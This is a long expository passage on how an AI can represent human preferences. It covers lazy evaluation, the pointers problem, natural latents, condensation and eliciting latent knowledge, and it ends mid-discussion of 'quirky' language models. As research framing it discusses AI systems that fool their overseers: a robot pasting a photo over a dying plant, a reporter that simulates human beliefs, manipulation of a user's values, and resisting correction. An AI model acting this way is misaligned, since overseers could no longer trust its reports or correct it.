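He first explains how an agent can model a world larger than itself. A short program can define an infinite list and compute each entry only when it is needed, which programmers call lazy evaluation. Similarly, the robot could store one rule for how a plant grows and use it for any plant in any greenhouse. It would work out the state of plant 17 only when a question about that plant came up, and would never go through all the plants.

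Preferences can work in the same way. Suppose the robot values every plant in a district of a million plants, and its utility is the sum

U = u₁ + u₂ + … + u₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀

where each term is 1 if that plant is alive and 0 if it is dead. The robot is deciding whether to tend plant 1 or idle, which makes no difference to the others. Then

EU(tend) − EU(idle) = (0.9 − 0.2) + 0 + 0 + … = 0.7

The robot should tend the plant, and it can work this out without knowing whether any other plant is alive. If tending also takes water from plant 2 and lowers its chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.4, the difference is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The robot can stop calculating as soon as it knows the sign of the difference. If it can show that the effects it hasn't examined add up to less than 0.6, they can't change the decision.

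Wentworth gives the example of a stranger in Mumbai. He values that person's happiness but doesn't have to think about it when making most decisions, because they have no effect there that he could predict.

This weakens the argument that an agent must be able to evaluate its utility function in order to use it. Suppose the robot's utility includes another term that depends on whether some distant program ever halts. No general method can compute this term, but if the robot can't affect it, its expected value is the same under every action and cancels out when the robot compares them. If there were infinitely many plants, each with the same chance of survival, expected utility would be infinite whatever the robot did, but tending would still add 0.7.

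A commenter on Demski's essay argued along these lines that people constantly optimize things they can't evaluate. A general can't calculate the probability of winning a war, but can tell that some actions make victory more likely. Demski replied that such judgments may be shortcuts learned from feedback. AlphaGo, for example, estimates how good a position is without playing the game to the end, but it learned to do this from finished games, which it could score. Comparing only the differences therefore saves the agent work when it decides, but something may still have to evaluate complete results while the agent learns.

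### When the unaffected terms matter

The shortcut requires the utility function to be a sum. *Separability*, a chapter of the same textbook, explains when a preference can be represented this way. A preference is strongly separable if its ranking of two options never depends on the respects in which they agree. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, with at least three respects and some technical conditions, a complete and transitive preference can be represented by a sum exactly when it is strongly separable.

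A preference for equality fails this test. Suppose the gardener wants four plants of the same height for a display. She would rather have the fourth plant at 20 cm than at 80 cm if the first three are 20 cm tall, and the reverse if they are 80 cm tall. A robot deciding whether to fertilize the fourth plant has to look at the other three, even though it can't change them.

Even when each respect can be judged separately, judging a change in two of them together can require knowing a third that stays the same. The chapter describes someone looking for a flat who always prefers a lower rent if the size and location are the same. At £500 a month, this person prefers a larger central flat to a smaller one by the beach, but at £400 the preference is reversed. So they can't choose between the two flats without knowing the rent, even though it is the same for both.

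A sum also saves memory. With ten yes-or-no facts, an arbitrary utility function may need 1,024 numbers, one for each combination, while a sum needs at most 20.

Even when utility is a sum, the robot must find all the terms that its action affects. Wentworth argues that noise wipes out most of an action's effects on distant things. That is plausible for effects that are as likely to help as to harm, but small effects in the same direction can add up. Suppose tending plant 1 lowers the water pressure slightly and reduces the chances of 1,000 other plants by 0.001 each. The robot might reasonably ignore any one of these effects, but the expected loss from all of them is 1 plant, more than the 0.7 gained.

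Copies of an agent make it less clear which terms its decision affects. If a thousand robots run the same code on the same input, a robot using causal decision theory would count only the plants its own hose affects, while one using Dai's updateless rule would count the effects of all thousand. The robot must therefore settle how it evaluates actions before it can decide which terms to leave out.

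### Small worlds

In Savage's theory, an action assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. One of his axioms, the sure-thing principle, also simplifies decisions: when comparing two actions, an agent can ignore any state in which they have the same outcome. For example, if frost would kill the plant whether or not the robot carries water to it, the robot can ignore the possibility of frost when deciding whether to do so. The principle differs from lazy evaluation in that it leaves out whole states rather than parts of each outcome.

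Savage applied his theory to "small worlds", which are simplified problems such as whether to break another egg into an omelette, rather than expecting anyone to list every state of the universe. The agent includes a few relevant states and outcomes, and gets the values of these outcomes from outside the problem.

A small world can leave out too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Savage's outcomes must include everything that matters to their value. If lemonade is better in hot weather, "I drink lemonade this weekend" is incomplete, and the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather". But as outcomes become more detailed, Savage's theory requires the agent to rank a larger number of impossible actions, such as one that leads to lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold.

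The sure-thing principle also assumes that the agent's choice doesn't affect the probabilities of the states. A smoker deciding whether to quit can't use "I live to 80" as a state, because quitting makes it more likely. The smoker needs other states, such as how their body reacts to smoke. To set up the small world, they must already know which facts are independent of their choice.

Demski thinks that we also need an account of how an agent extends a small world that turns out to be too small, and how different small worlds fit together. Jeffrey's rule provides part of this. Suppose the robot values two plants equally and is deciding whether to tend the first. It thinks there is a 0.25 chance that the water tank is low, in which case tending the first plant leaves too little water for the second:

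| | Tank full (0.75) | Tank low (0.25) | Without looking at the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tend the first plant | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Idle | 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 | 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 | 1.1 |

In the small world without the tank, "tend" is worth 1.6 and "idle" 1.1, so the robot tends the plant. In the larger world, it idles if it finds the tank low. The two worlds agree on the value of tending because 1.6 is the weighted average of 1.8, its value when the tank isn't low, and 1.0, its value when it is. If checking the tank takes no effort, doing so raises the expected value from 1.6 to 0.75 × 1.8 + 0.25 × 1.1 = 1.625, a gain of only 0.025 plants. The robot could reasonably skip the check if it takes much effort. But it can work this out only after it has thought of the tank, and Jeffrey's rule doesn't specify which details to consider.

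## Saying what the variables in a preference refer to

In the greenhouse calculations, "the plant is alive" stood for a fact about a plant, but inside the robot it is only a latent variable. If the robot is supposed to act on the gardener's preference, her mind and the robot's memory each contain such a variable, distinct from the plant itself.

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) sees the difficulty of saying what a preference's variables refer to as the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI with human values. In programming, a pointer is a stored address that leads to data somewhere else. People experience variables such as "tree" or "my friend's happiness" as pointers to things in the world, and Wentworth asks what those variables point to.

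Human preferences seem to be defined over the actual world, but described in terms of high-level objects, some of which may not exist. People had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so they don't value complete physical states. They don't value their own estimates either, because someone who wants her friends to be happy isn't satisfied if they only look happy to her.

### An ideal agent as a stand-in for a person

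Wentworth's person has a causal model of the world, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. She picks the action a that maximizes

E[u(X) given do(A = a)]

Here X stands for all the variables in her model and u is her utility function. The expression do(A = a) means that she sets the action herself and counts only the action's effects, as causal decision theory recommends. Wentworth also gives her a clean Cartesian boundary, so the problems that follow don't come from the world interfering with her mind.

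In the gardener's model, watering might affect soil moisture, which affects the plant's health, which affects the colour of its leaves. She observes the watering and the leaves, but she cares about the health. Because she evaluates her model lazily, her utility can also depend on variables that she will never compute and whose values she may never learn. Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to engrave your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. You would care whether your name was really on the plaque, even though you might never find out.

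The formula contains both u(X), how good things are, and E[u(X)], her estimate of how good they are. If the robot pastes the photo without telling her, she sees green leaves and becomes certain that the plant is alive, although its true chance of survival is 0.2. She wants the robot to raise u and would object if it raised only her estimate. But u takes "health" as its input, and only her model defines that variable.

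The pointers problem is to specify which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to define "correspond". Some latent variables, such as "tree", clearly have a counterpart. Trees are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien could notice that examining one tree reveals something about others. Other latent variables, such as "perpetual motion machine", probably have no counterpart.

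A helper that uses the person's model may therefore predict badly, but if it uses a better model of its own, the variables in her utility function may not refer to anything in that model. The helper's designers can't solve this by improving its model, because they don't get to choose the one in the person's head.

### Three attempts that fail

Suppose an AI tries to learn what a person wants by showing her pictures from possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In 100 of these worlds there is a genocide in an obscure country, but mass graves appear in the pictures from only 10. She ranks those 10 low, and the other 90 as high as peaceful worlds. The hypothesis that she objects to genocide fits only 10 of these rankings, while the hypothesis that she objects to graves in the news fits all 100. The AI therefore learns to prefer worlds where killings stay out of the news, and more pictures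 of the same kind would only make it more confident.

Wentworth says the AI has learned to raise E[u(X)] instead of u(X). He points out that this diagnosis assumes u(X) has a real value that the estimate can differ from, and whether it does is part of the pointers problem.

The AI could instead describe the actions it might take and let the person rank those, much as the overseer of an approval-directed agent does. This would work if she could work out all the consequences, if her model predicted them correctly, and if her model could represent the actions. A premodern thinker's model, for example, might not have been able to represent genetic engineering. The second condition is hard even to state, because we normally judge a model by how well it predicts observations. Here the model would have to be accurate about latent variables, and it is unclear what accuracy means for a variable that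 may not correspond to anything in the world.

A third approach is to infer the person's values from what she does, but this can't show how much she cares about strangers she can't affect. Suppose her utility is u₁ + w × u₂, where u₂ is the happiness of those strangers. When she compares two actions, the second term cancels, so she makes the same choices whether w is 0 or 1,000. She therefore doesn't need to think about the strangers when choosing, and an observer can't infer w from her choices.

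One commenter suggested looking at indirect evidence, such as which charities she supports. Wentworth replied that choices carry too little information. If she can give a dollar to any one of n people and picks the third, we learn that she ranks that option highest, but not how she ranks the others.

He also showed that behaviour can't even reveal whether a preference is about latent variables. Suppose the gardener shares the robot's beliefs about the photo and values only a living plant. We can average over the state she can't see and get a utility function over what she sees and does:

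| What she sees and does | Utility |
|---|---|
| Green, without the photo | 1 |
| Green, with the photo | 0.2 |
| Brown, without the photo | 0 |

A gardener who valued these combinations for their own sake would make the same choices. But the two gardeners would want different things from a helper. If the robot secretly kept the plant behind the photo alive, only the first gardener would benefit.

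de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more optimistic about what an observer can infer. He has never had occasion to run from a scorpion in his bedroom, yet anyone can guess that he wouldn't want one there, because it threatens other things that people value. He proposes that an AI infer values from other values, using the person's beliefs about causes. An outcome is worth its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other outcomes. For example, if flu is worth −100 to someone and she believes that a vaccine lowers her risk from 10% to 4%, being vaccinated is worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her. A utility function would record the 6 but not the reason for it, so it couldn't predict that the 6 would fall to 0 if flu died out.

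This method extends a few observed choices to many unobserved cases. It doesn't help with the strangers if she values their happiness for its own sake, because then there is no further goal to infer it from. It also relies on the person's beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do for someone who smokes only because he wrongly thinks it is harmless.

### Ghosts

Wentworth gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Her preference is about whether the ghosts are actually happy, not just whether she believes they are. Since ghosts don't exist, the variable in her preference has no referent.

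Several readers saw no problem. One pointed out that "if ghosts exist, I want them to be happy" makes sense even to someone who doesn't believe in ghosts. Another thought that at worst the person and her AI would waste some effort. Both replies seem right if ghosts are a minor concern.

Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, gives a harder case. Suppose nearly everyone in a society tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and justifies honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by what the ancestors would want. If a member of this society learned that there are no ghosts, she would eventually settle on a new outlook, and a good enough model of her could predict it. But she doesn't trust that reaction in advance. She might keep the old rules out of habit or drop them in despair, and she would want time to think about which was wise. An AI that acted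 on its prediction of her first reaction would satisfy values she doesn't endorse.

Her behaviour may not settle what she values either. One commenter observed that someone who lights incense for the ghosts may also like incense or want to fit in with the neighbours. When she learns that the ghosts don't exist, she loses one motive, but the others may remain, and an AI would have to judge which of them count as values.

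Most doubtful concepts are less clear-cut than ghosts, and Demski gives depression as an example. Many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that reinforce one another, though people talk about it as a single hidden cause. An AI whose model contains all of these problems and the links between them, but no variable for depression, could still do a great deal of good, since the suffering is real. It could also go wrong by trying to convince people that their depression is cured, which is one way to act on a variable that exists only in those people's models.

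### Demski's variations

Demski thinks people who discuss the pointers problem often mean different problems by it, and he distinguishes five. All five matter because of Goodhart's law, which here means that an approximation to someone's values is almost never good enough once something optimizes it hard.

| Problem | In the greenhouse |
|---|---|
| **Amplified values:** what it would mean for a person to evaluate things better than she can | The gardener cares about every plant in the district but can't inspect them all |
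| **Compressed pointers:** how to aim at someone's values without a full description of them | The robot must "do what the gardener wants" before it knows what that is |
| **Identifiability:** many sets of values fit the same behaviour | She waters the plant because she wants it alive and plans well, or because she wants it dead and plans terribly |
| **Ontology mismatch:** the helper's model lacks her variables | She thinks about health, while the robot's model has sap pressure and cell damage |
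| **Manipulation:** changing her values may be easier than satisfying them | The robot persuades her to prefer cacti |

Wentworth's essay is mainly about ontology mismatch and partly about the problem of amplified values. The identifiability problem is worse than it looks, because the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong showed that favouring the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour barely helps to identify what they want. For example, "wants the plant alive and plans well" and "wants it dead and plans as badly as possible" differ by little more than two minus signs, so they are about equally simple. Armstrong concludes that the AI needs further assumptions about people. Demski adds that people must already have such assumptions, since they often judge correctly what others want.

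Demski finds no complete solution to manipulation. The robot could serve only the gardener's current preferences. Talking her into cacti would then gain nothing, but the robot's goal would change whenever hers did. If it served the preferences she had when she switched it on, its goal would be stable, but it might resist her later corrections. Under another proposal, which Demski attributes to Armstrong, the AI plans as if nothing it says could change its user's values. This can produce absurd plans. If Sally and Ben would react identically to the same message, an AI that treats only Sally as immune to persuasion will prepare for them to react differently.

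### Borrowing the person's beliefs as well

In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Demski argued that a helper should use the person's prior as well as her utility function, because expected value depends on both beliefs and utilities. A prior is the set of probabilities someone starts with, including how she would change her mind given new evidence. If an AI is convinced that the moon is made of blue cheese, its plans may look terrible to the person it serves, even if it has her exact utility function.

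For example, suppose the robot thinks the plant's roots are rotting and wants to cut them back. The gardener believes that plants hate having their roots cut. Their models give these chances of survival:

| | If the robot's model is right | If the gardener's model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the roots | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Leave them | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If she gives the robot's model a probability t of being right, cutting is better by her estimate when 0.9t + 0.3(1 − t) exceeds 0.2t + 0.8(1 − t), or when t is above 5/12 (about 0.42). If she starts at t = 0.2, a robot that relied on its own beliefs would cut immediately, while one that relied on her current opinion would leave the roots alone.

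A robot that uses her prior updates it on everything the robot has seen. Suppose the robot's model twice gave a probability of 0.9 to something that then happened, while hers gave it 0.5. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the robot's model by 1.8, from 0.25 to 0.45 and then to 0.81. By her own standards, t should now be about 0.45, so the robot should cut. Demski concludes that nothing is lost by using her prior when the AI's model deserves her trust, because updating her prior on the evidence will lead to trust in that model too.

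Kosoy agrees with Demski but notes that if the AI has the same prior as its user, and the user already acts nearly optimally given that prior, it isn't obvious how the AI could do better. Kosoy answers that the AI has other ways of observing and acting, including access to a computer that can work out far more than the user can.

When Demski made an earlier proposal of this kind, many readers were appalled, because human beliefs are often badly wrong. The objection is weaker if the helper uses a person's prior rather than their current opinions. De Font-Reaulx's smoker has a false belief, but he presumably also thinks that medical studies are evidence. A helper that applied his prior to those studies would conclude that he shouldn't smoke.

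But a prior can't correct every error. If the gardener gives root rot a probability of zero, the odds stay at zero however often the robot is right. Human reasoning also has systematic faults that we wouldn't want a machine to copy. Demski therefore means the prior that people would endorse on reflection, which may differ from any prior we could extract from their brains or behaviour. People have often discovered that something they valued wasn't real, and they have views about better and worse ways to respond. He wants the AI to learn these views and apply them to cases such as the ghosts.

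This lets people defer to an AI that knows more than they do. Demski compares this deference to trusting a psychiatrist who has won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression. You may think she judges how depressed you are better than you do, even though "depression" is a variable in your model. Similarly, he wants the AI to estimate a variable in a way that, according to the person's own beliefs, tracks the truth. If the AI aimed only to match the person's estimate, it could succeed by fooling the person.

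The proposal answers the objection that the AI would inherit every human mistake, but "what she would endorse on reflection" is also a latent variable, in the AI's model of the person, and somebody has to say what it refers to. Different ways of reflecting may lead her to different conclusions, and the AI may influence which one she uses. Wentworth accepts that such questions need philosophical work. He disagrees with Demski about how often they will arise, because he expects a general method to find matches between models in most cases and to report an error in the rest.

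### People without utility functions

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, doubts that people have a utility function. He thinks human values consist of many separate influences on decisions, which he calls shards. One shard might make someone more likely to buy ice cream when she passes a shop, and another might make her protect her family. On this view, learning that ghosts don't exist would stop a few shards from influencing her decisions and leave most of the others unchanged. Turner grants that one could construct a mind whose values nearly all depend on one doubtful variable, but he isn't very worried by the possibility.

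Turner also questions whether anybody needs an exact specification. The human reward system contains no precise description of friendship or honesty, yet people come to care about both. He would rather ask what kind of training reliably makes an AI care about people, whatever concepts it thinks in.

Demski also has doubts about utility functions and is willing to replace them with expected values for propositions. He and Turner eventually agreed that part of their dispute was about words, since by a "prior" Demski meant whatever makes people learn the way they do. Wentworth replied to Turner that designers still need to know which values they want the finished system to have, and that those values must match what people want in every respect that matters. He answered a related objection by noting that we can represent someone who can't rank every pair of options as a group of agents that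 can, and that each member still values latent variables.

Turner's argument seems strong against methods that try to extract one hidden function from behaviour. It is a weaker objection to asking what preferences refer to. A shard that makes someone protect her family responds to her model of them, and a helper still has to know whether she wants them to be safe or wants to feel that they are.

### If the machine already knows what the words mean

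Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made what is probably the most important objection in the comments on Wentworth's essay. He argues that a highly capable AI will understand English very well, including what a wiser version of the speaker would want the words to refer to. We can therefore pick out the variable in its model that matches "healthy plant" just by saying "healthy plant". We would still have to make the AI care about that variable, which Ngo calls the motivation problem. This problem doesn't depend on whether people care about things that don't exist, such as ghosts. An alien that fully understands what humans mean by happiness but is indifferent to it already has the pointer and lacks the motivation.

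Wentworth answered that the AI's knowledge isn't enough, because people have to be able to use it. Suppose we train an AI to maximize how often someone presses a button, and she promises to press it if the AI designs a fusion generator for her. The AI may know exactly what she intends and still give her a design with side effects she won't notice until she has pressed the button. Some variable in the AI may match her intention, but she has to know which one, or have some other way to build it into the training signal.

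Ngo replied that this makes the pointer depend on the machine. An alien that obeys every command needs only an English phrase, while one that learns through rewards needs labelled examples, and one that can change only through surgery needs a map of its neurons. "Pointer" then seems to be another name for a whole alignment scheme. Wentworth thinks all three cases require a correct specification. The phrase must cover everything the alien wouldn't guess, the examples must reward the right thing in every respect, and the map must show the right neurons. He leaves the task of making a system follow its specification to other research.

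Another commenter found two meanings of "understand" in the debate. An AI might translate a person's concepts into its own so that both refer to the same things, or it might predict very accurately what she will say and do when she hears certain words. The second ability doesn't guarantee the first. A robot that can predict when the gardener will say "healthy" will also predict that she will say it about a dying plant with dyed leaves.

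This exchange was mostly about hypothetical machines. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argues that GPT-4 changes the debate. Matthew Barnett distinguishes between an AI that understands human values, a function people can consult to learn how good an outcome is, and an AI that cares about the result. An AI that only understood human values might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 answers when asked, and Barnett judges that it tells good outcomes from bad ones nearly as reliably as an average person. He therefore thinks it is easier to build such a function than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had suggested, but he doesn't claim to have solved the problem of making an AI care. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that he had never expected superintelligent machines to have trouble modelling reality accurately.

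*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) goes further and treats the ability to convey human intentions to a computer as a paradigm change. In one of its examples, a child asks where to find the farm that the family dog went to, and the model infers what probably happened and tells the child to ask their parents. The essay also describes how developers now train models using ordinary language. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write a short list of principles in English, and the model uses them to generate its own training data. According to the essay, what remains is to choose good values, keep them from being overridden, and make them hold up in unfamiliar situations. It concedes that alignment in current models is brittle and that deliberate tricks easily get around it.

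These developments weaken Wentworth's reply to Ngo. In 2020 he could say that English phrases were no use for building training signals, but developers now use them for that. An AI's concepts also no longer seem likely to be too alien to express ordinary human wishes. If the gardener asks a current model whether putting a photo over the lens counts as looking after the plant, it will answer no.

Other parts of the problem remain. A model judges outcomes from the description it receives, so it may miss the mass graves if a report omits them, just as a person would. A thorough search for plans also tends to find the judge's mistakes, and a judge as good as an average person makes many. Average human judgement also can't settle what the believers in ghosts should do next, since they don't know themselves. Commenters on Barnett's essay noticed that the two sides meant different things by "human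 values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked, and his opponents meant what people would conclude after ideal reflection. Language models provide what people say directly, but they can provide the conclusions of ideal reflection only as far as people can describe how to reach them.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the words of a language model refer to anything. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that a model's internal states can refer to things in the world, because training on human preferences can give those states the function of tracking the world. In limited domains, training to predict text may be enough, and cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, which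 language models can't plausibly have. A designer may not have to settle this disagreement. A thermometer has no intentions, but its readings are useful because they vary with the temperature. Similarly, a robot's "healthy" is useful if it varies with the plant's health, including in situations nobody has tested.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth still aims to look through an AI's internal concepts for a suitable target and direct the AI's search at it. He hopes to do this with a theory of which concepts different minds will share, and his main result so far concerns what he calls natural latents. A commenter objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, so an AI might have no natural equivalent. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (Wentworth, 2024) describes an extreme case, in which a faithful translation of human concepts would be too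 long to fit inside the machine, and full alignment with human values would be impossible. The fluency of current models is evidence against that extreme, but weaker evidence against a milder mismatch, in which the robot's concept of health agrees with the gardener's for every plant she has seen, but not for one with dyed leaves.

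## Finding the matching concept in another model

The gardener wants a healthy plant, but the robot's model may represent only sap pressure and cell damage. For the robot to act on her preference, someone has to find what in its model corresponds to "healthy" in hers. Researchers call this search ontology identification. It is narrower than the pointers problem because both models already exist and the designer is looking for one concept. A method that Peter de Blanc proposed in 2011 instead maps every state of one model to states of another.

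The robot's model may contain no matching concept. If it does contain one, the designer still has to tell it apart from similar variables, such as one for how healthy the plant looks.

### Natural latents

Two models can make the same predictions but work quite differently inside, so matching predictions don't guarantee shared concepts. People do seem to share concepts, however. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out the likely meanings before hearing it. They look for conditions under which one agent can be certain that another shares her concept.

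Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent variable that explains how the parts are related. In Alice's case, once she knows the value of her latent Λ, learning about one part tells her nothing more about the other:

P(X₁ and X₂ given Λ) = P(X₁ given Λ) × P(X₂ given Λ)

This condition is called mediation. The second condition, redundancy, requires that either part alone is enough to work out the latent:

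Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. For example, two distant regions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, which we can measure in either one. Once we know the temperature, knowing the positions of the molecules in one region doesn't help us predict those in the other.

Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, exactly when hers is natural. The proof has two halves:

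- If Alice's latent is natural, both parts contain the information in it. Bob's latent accounts for everything the parts have in common, so it must contain that information too.
- Bob is free to use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially explains its own relation to X₂. If Alice's latent is a function of whatever he uses, it must be a function of X₁. The same argument applies to X₂, so her latent is natural.

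The theorem also holds approximately. We can measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If Bob's latent fails mediation by at most ε₁ bits, and each part leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

Suppose half the plants in a greenhouse are alive. Each leaf is green with probability 0.9 on a living plant and 0.1 on a dead one, independently of the other leaves. After seeing one leaf, the gardener has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the plant is alive. After seeing nine, the gardener has only about 0.005 bits. If the gardener treats two batches of nine leaves from the same plant as the two parts, "alive" is very nearly a natural latent. A robot that makes the same predictions as the gardener about both batches, and fully explains how they are related,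 must have enough information to infer "alive" to within 0.01 bits, even if it thinks only about sap and cells.

The paper's example uses a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, meaning whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two medians usually agree unless the bias is close to 1/2, and the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. Because the bias fully explains the relation between the batches, the theorem implies that it determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

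Translation doesn't work in the other direction, because the bias can't be recovered from the median alone. A median of "heads" is consistent with a bias of 0.6 or 0.9. The median isn't a natural latent, because even when we know it, one batch still gives us information about the other. The bias is approximately natural, since either batch gives a good estimate of it.

The theorem's guarantee depends on which parts Alice chooses. Suppose somebody sometimes dyes dead plants so that their leaves look exactly like those of living plants. Nine green leaves now show only that the plant is alive or dyed, and a robot could predict both batches perfectly with a single variable for "green plant". The theorem no longer guarantees that the robot's model can express "alive". Alice could restore the guarantee by choosing parts that dye doesn't affect, such as the roots and the sap, if the robot makes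 the same predictions about them as she does. Even then, the theorem only establishes that a translation exists. It doesn't provide a way to find the translation, which could be extremely complicated.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, has a similar aim but starts from how agents use information. Demski explains it in *Condensation* using the example of an information desk. A clerk answers questions from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The goal is to organize the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible.

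Suppose visitors ask how to grow tomatoes and how to grow cucumbers. Each answer takes 10 pages, and 4 of those pages, about watering, are the same in both:

| Arrangement | Pages for one question | Pages for both |
|---|---|---|
| A separate notebook for each answer | 10 | 20 |
| One notebook for everything | 16 | 16 |
| A notebook on watering and one for each crop | 10 | 16 |

The third arrangement is at least as good as the others no matter what the visitors ask, and it contains "watering" as a separate concept. Ordinary compression minimizes only the total length, so it need not keep watering separate from the rest.

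In the probabilistic version, latent variables take the place of notebooks and bits take the place of pages. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the latents it retrieves contain exactly as much information as the answers. Eisenstat proved that two nearly perfect condensations of the same variables must approximately correspond. The correspondence holds when each latent is taken together with the more general ones above it, much as a notebook on fluid mechanics may make sense only alongside one on differential equations.

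Wentworth and Lorell's theory assumes much more about Alice's latent than about Bob's, which only has to explain how the parts are related. Eisenstat's theory assumes that both agents organize their information well for the same questions. Under that assumption, his theorem matches a whole system of concepts, including those that bear on only some of the questions.

Some information can't be condensed perfectly. For example, a staircase might have two switches, each set at random, and a lamp that is on when exactly one switch is up. Any two of these three facts are unrelated, so no notebook can usefully hold what two of them have in common. Storing each fact in its own notebook takes 3 bits, although 2 bits are enough to work out all three. Demski adds that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and that the rule for fetching notebooks seems artificial.

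In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat no longer requires a latent to be recoverable from every variable it affects, only from any large enough group of them. In one example, the latents are the biases of many dice, and each observation is the sum of rolls of two different dice. One sum gives little information about either die, but many sums together reveal the biases. If the latents also affect sufficiently different sets of observations, those in two such models should match one to one. Otherwise, a few latents in one model may jointly determine one in the other. This could happen with a picture of a tree if one latent describes the whole tree and others describe branches nearly as large. Eisenstat would like less artificial examples.

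The June 2026 post *A Test Suite for Concepts* similarly complains that the usual examples of natural latents are gases, coins, dogs and trees, while alignment discussions are often about friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes a list of concepts to test the theory on, from balls and oranges to a particular dog called Fido, monogamy and consciousness. One reader doubted that even "chair" would qualify, because what chairs have in common is that a person can sit on them. If so, a mind with no interest in sitting might have no reason to form the concept. The post's author still hopes that some concepts are so useful that nearly all agents will acquire them, and considers this an empirical question.

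### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if the robot's model contains the right concept, a designer still has to find it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider an AI that guards a diamond. Part of the AI, called the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the security camera will show. People choose the plan whose predicted video looks best, but that plan may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering. The problem is getting the predictor to report what it represents.

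The obvious method is to add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal state. People train it on cases simple enough that they know the answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator finds the predictor's variables for the diamond and converts them into human terms. A human simulator answers with what it predicts a person would conclude from the plan and the video.

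In the greenhouse, suppose the gardener asks whether the camera is showing the real plant:

| Case | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No photo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A crooked photo with visible tape | Yes | No | No |
| A photo she can't distinguish from the plant | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters get a perfect score in training if the gardener labels every case correctly. If she sometimes labels a case wrongly, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces her mistakes. Natural latents don't determine which reporter training will find, because even if "the plant is alive" is a function of the predictor's variables, "the gardener will think the plant is alive" is one too.

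Christiano and colleagues tried to find training data that would favour the translator. For example, a person could invent a way to fool the camera and then label the case correctly, since she knows what she did. But a reporter could pass this test by simulating a person who checks for every trick a human could devise, and it would still miss a trick based on physics that nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but training a predictor may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than explaining it to people, so the predictor could still know things that people don't. People could also adopt whichever model predicts best, but that model might have no variable for "diamond", and they would no longer know how to label the cases.

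Another approach is to penalize complexity. The human simulator needs a model of a whole person, so this penalty might favour the translator. But if the predictor's model is large and strange enough, translating even one concept could be more complicated than simulating a person. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, though Christiano and colleagues consider it more promising.

They also considered penalizing reporters that rely on the last things the predictor computes, such as the finished video. Suppose a robber first makes the camera always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is compromised, a reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, before the predictor has computed whether the robber takes it. A reporter that answers "safe" at that point finishes sooner than the translator.

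A later proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator ignores most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would find plausible, so its answers vary with the state but don't depend on what is true.

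These counterexamples don't show that ordinary training produces human simulators. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely, because they want methods that will still work on much more capable systems. We need experiments to find out what happens in practice.

### Reading a model's knowledge

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, making 96 models. They trained each one to answer correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and to make a systematic mistake if it mentions Bob. On addition questions, for example, Bob's answer is the true sum with its first digit raised by one, so he accepts 34 + 25 = 69.

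The researchers then used only prompts with Alice to train probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. Such a probe could learn to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, since the two always agree for Alice and can differ only on prompts with Bob.

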